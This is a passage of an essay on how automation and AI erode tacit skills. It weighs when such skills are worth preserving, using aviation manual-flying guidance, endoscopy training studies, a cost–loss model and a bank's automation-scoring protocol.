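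Even if AI did cause a fall in hiring, that would not show that anyone had learned less. Firms might train a smaller group more thoroughly, and the juniors they promoted sooner might learn faster. The studies also do not follow the people who were not hired. Ide mentions press reports that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model predicts this, but graduates would probably do the same in any weak job market.

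A less prestigious firm can sometimes be at least as good a place to learn. Some residents in Beane's study got more practice with the surgical robot by moving to hospitals that had less experience with it. This cannot happen in Ide's model because of its assumption that the most skilled expert always passes on the most skill.

Conversely, firms can hire plenty of juniors and teach them little. In March 2026, a survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported in McKinsey Quarterly, found that nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to reduce hiring. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. These are employers' impressions, published by a consultancy, but they suggest that juniors may get less of the practice they need even at firms whose hiring figures look healthy.

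## When is a skill worth preserving, and what preserves it?

Some skills that juniors no longer practise may not be worth learning. Few engineers can use a slide rule today, and hardly anyone thinks engineering is worse for it. Calculators are cheap and reliable, and engineers can spend the time they save on something else.

In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) accept that calculators may erode people's arithmetic but say that people usually regard such trade-offs as progress. They say AI might likewise let doctors concentrate on the parts of patient care that matter more, but they want to safeguard life-critical skills such as resuscitation.

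They were answering a letter by Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, which suggests that tools often reshape skills rather than erode them. Its example is the scope guide, a visual aid for steering the tube in a colonoscopy. According to the letter, trainees learn to combine the guide with what they feel and see, and can adapt when it is absent. The letter gives no data for this.

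Aviation shows that automation can be worth having even if it erodes some skills. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional air safety group for the Americas, cites Airbus figures showing that newer generations of airliners have fewer fatal accidents per flight. Automation doesn't account for all of that improvement, since newer aircraft are better in other ways too. But an airline that banned the autopilot to preserve its pilots' manual skills would probably make flying more dangerous.

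Losing a skill matters if the tool can fail or someone can withdraw it, as managers did at the accounting firm. It also matters if people need the skill to check the tool's output, or if it is a step towards another skill they still need, as sewing was for the apprentice tailors who went on to cut cloth. Skill with a slide rule meets almost none of these conditions, although using one made engineers work out for themselves where the decimal point went, which is a useful check on a calculator.

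### Comparing the cost of practice with the expected loss

An organization should pay for practice if

p × L > C

where C is the yearly cost of practice, p is the chance that people will need the skill in a given year, and L is the extra loss if they don't have it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight accountants rely on a program. Each could spend two days a year doing the work by hand, at $500 a day, so the practice would cost $8,000 a year. The chance of losing the program in any year is 5 per cent, and if the accountants could no longer do the work by hand, errors and retraining would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so the practice is worth paying for. If the chance were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be only $4,000, and the firm should let the skill lapse.

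The accountants may also need the skill to check the program. If practice lets them catch one extra error a year that would have cost $5,000, the total benefit at the 2 per cent risk is $9,000, and practice is worthwhile again.

The firm could also have only some of its accountants practise. At the 5 per cent risk, practice for all eight yields a net gain of $2,000 a year. Practice for only two would cost $2,000, and if those two could prevent half of the loss by doing the hardest cases and teaching the others, the net gain would be $3,000. However, the two might leave, as the key user at the real accounting firm did.

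L depends on how quickly people can relearn the skill and whether they will have time to. The accountants needed about two years to relearn theirs. According to a 2011 thesis by Puentes, cited by RASG-PA, flying skill can recover to as much as 75 per cent of proficiency after five minutes of practice. A pilot whose autopilot fails in clear weather at high altitude may have those five minutes, but one descending through cloud may not.

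p and L are also harder to estimate when many organizations use the same AI model. The accounting firm could hire consultants who still understood the method. If a shared model failed, every firm would want those consultants at once, and the consultants might have come to depend on the same model.

### A scoring protocol from a bank's AI lab

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a more detailed method, developed at an AI lab of the bank Santander. A role is a candidate for automation only if automating it would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. It then has to score below 0.70 on each of four risks, one of which is tacit knowledge erosion (TKE):

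TKE = 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

All three inputs run from 0 to 1:

- κ is codifiability, which depends on how much expert judgement the role needs, how often exceptions arise and how good the documentation is.
- IR is irreversibility, which depends on the experience and training the role requires and on whether only a few people have the knowledge.
- CM is criticality, which depends on how much harm an error does and how many other tasks rely on the role.

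If the score is 0.70 or more, the organization should keep a person in the role.

One of the paper's examples is a role that needs five years' experience and a lot of expert judgement, and where errors have a high impact. It has a κ of 0.41, an IR of 0.44 and a CM of 0.64, so

TKE = 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56

The role passes this test. It would pass with any other weights too, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component, here 0.64.

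The weights matter more for roles near the threshold. A hypothetical role with a κ of 0.1, an IR of 0.5 and a CM of 0.6 scores 0.69, so the organization could automate it under this test. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the role would score about 0.73 and stay with a person.

The weights are based mainly on expert opinion. Staff at the lab agreed on them in early 2026, drawing on research about automation bias and the governance of algorithms. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call them a governance choice and expect other industries to set their own. The researchers are still comparing the protocol's results with the outcomes of past automation decisions, and have not yet measured whether two analysts would rate the same role alike.

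Adding the three parts is also questionable. A role that is as hard as possible to codify and to restore scores 0.70 and stays with a person, even if its CM is 0 and errors hardly matter. A fully codifiable role with the maximum IR and CM scores only 0.60, so it does not. In the p × L comparison, by contrast, a skill whose loss would do no harm is not worth preserving, however tacit it is.

Some of the example scores are hard to believe. Coaching managers and deciding how to respond when computer systems break down each get a TKE of only 0.08, though the paper describes the second role as the organization's last line of defence. By the paper's own formulas, that role can score 0.08 only if an error in it has a low or medium impact. The protocol still keeps people in both roles, but because of other risks, to resilience in the breakdown role and to trust in coaching.

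Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also assume that TKE rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. The role that scores 0.56 today would reach 0.71 after five years, and the protocol would then call for a new decision. But by then the people who could do the work might have left or lost the skill. The organization would do better to test these people without AI every year.

Even so, the protocol makes managers ask about exceptions, documentation and manual backups before they automate anything. Such questions might have helped the managers at the accounting firm.

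### Practice without the tool

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on keeping up a skill that automation has largely taken over. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions permit, sometimes for entire departures and arrivals. The captain should decide case by case, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

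The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and adds that familiar, repetitive exercises may not reveal how skilled a pilot is. It also recommends unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or help from controllers. Both documents are advisory, but American rules require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall.

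The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also advisory, asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise manual flying on commercial flights. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Testing pilots from both groups in the same simulator would show whether the policies affect manual flying skill, provided the pilots were otherwise similar.

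The evidence supports practice but does not show how much is enough. Ebbatson and *Flying the Needles* linked recent practice to more precise flying, but neither study assigned pilots to practise. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that recent practice made no significant difference during arrival and approach in a study by Casner and colleagues, but with only 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The FAA therefore advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number.

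An airline's written policy may also follow the advice while its pilots hardly practise. RASG-PA cites data from three large airlines showing an average of less than five minutes of manual flying per flight. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, says that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations. EASA recommends using the same monitoring to check whether manual practice does more good than harm. To reduce the conflict, RASG-PA suggests that airlines tolerate larger deviations from crews who are practising.

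One respondent in Halldale's report said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. If that is common, letting each crew decide how much to practise gives the least practice to the pilots who need it most. A quota would avoid this problem, though nobody knows how large it should be.

Pilots may not notice that they need practice. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but on all five manoeuvres they performed below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Organizations should therefore test unassisted skill rather than rely on people's own assessments.

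Simulators are the obvious place for such tests and for practising emergencies too dangerous to create in a real aircraft. But the presenter of the survey in Halldale's report called simulators forgiving and thought that pilots gain confidence mainly from real flights. For medicine, Lei and colleagues suggest that simulated cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree might train doctors to check AI output, but they do not report a test.

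In offices and hospitals, the equivalent of hand-flying is scheduled work without AI. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies offer only indirect and conflicting evidence about its effect on skill. Doctors in both countries kept doing some examinations without the detection aid, but neither study compared this with using the aid for every examination.

The forgetting equation gives a rough idea of how much unassisted work people might need. If they do a constant share h of the work themselves, their experience eventually settles at h times what it would be if they did all of it. If labour per unit falls by 20 per cent whenever experience doubles, people who do half the work would need about 25 per cent more time per task than if they did all of it, and people who do a tenth would need about twice as long. The 20 per cent figure is a rule of thumb from factories and may not apply to judgement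 at all, but these estimates suggest that an occasional day without AI preserves basic competence better than it preserves speed.

Organizations can also automate only part of a task. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) cites experiments in which automating information collection could improve people's awareness of a situation, while automating the decision reduced it. People who stay involved in decisions also recover better when automation fails. A hospital could therefore let software gather a patient's results and have the nurse judge whether the patient is getting worse before seeing the software's assessment.

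### Measures that rest mainly on expert opinion

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a training curriculum for doctors who use AI. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out its six statements. Each won at least 80 per cent agreement in an anonymous vote. They could not grade the evidence in the usual way because there were no prospective studies, which follow people forward from a planned start. The vote shows that specialists agree, but it is not evidence that the curriculum preserves skill.

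The statements say that doctors should have basic competence in endoscopy before they use AI, and that training should teach them not to rely on it exclusively. They also say that hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. This monitoring is sensible, but to detect skill loss, a hospital would need to record some examinations done without AI.

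The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start, because the evidence is too limited. Lei and colleagues say early use might reinforce careful inspection, and they cite a study in which doctors trained with a detection aid found more in the long term. But they say it might also make trainees dependent on AI.

Protecting junior roles is another measure supported mostly by indirect evidence. If people can acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside experts, as Ide assumes, a firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of experts. The comparison of open and robotic surgery shows that trainees lose practice when their help becomes optional, but it doesn't show that a guaranteed post would restore that practice. A protected role also has to let juniors practice the skill, which the apprentice butchers' jobs at the wrapping machine did not.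 The kind of AI that juniors use matters too. In the Turkish trial, a guided tutor largely avoided the harm done by an open chatbot.

A firm can also record what experts know before they leave. Brekke and Yu (2026), in *Why your company keeps forgetting what it knows*, describe a specialist who takes a year of parental leave. Her files remain, but a colleague preparing a planning document six months later gets two critical dependencies wrong. Brekke and Yu recommend AI systems built for particular roles, which supply relevant knowledge when someone makes a decision. Experts would have to approve what enters the system's memory so that half-correct interpretations do not spread. The article is an opinion piece and reports no trial.

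*Governing generative AI for tacit knowledge retention* (2026) considers using AI as a go-between: an expert explains her work to the AI, and novices learn by talking to it. The paper warns that this creates new risks for the accuracy of the knowledge, people's motivation and teaching, and it leaves testing to future work. The tests of instruction files show that written expertise can help AI agents complete more tasks, but not that people who read the files, or ask an AI model about them, acquire the expert's judgement.

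### Where the two views give different advice

If the specialist in Brekke and Yu's example gives three months' notice of her leave, supporters of the representational view would have her spend that time writing down which files matter and in what order. Practice theorists would have her colleague prepare the planning document while she watches and corrects him. If the two dependencies were just missing from the files, a few written lines would have prevented the mistakes and would also help the next person. But if she recognises dependencies by a feel for how such projects go wrong, her colleague needs to work through several cases with her.

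Before an experienced employee leaves, the firm can test whether a colleague needs better notes or more practice. It could give him her notes and an old project, and ask him to prepare that project's document alone. If one sentence from her corrects a mistake, she should add it to the notes. If he understands her explanation but makes the same kind of mistake on the next project, he needs practice.

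Organizations also have to consider how much time people will have when they need the skill. Someone preparing a planning document can stop and look something up, so a good record may be enough. A pilot flying an approach has much less time, and the simulator pilots who misused their charts needed practice more than clearer charts.
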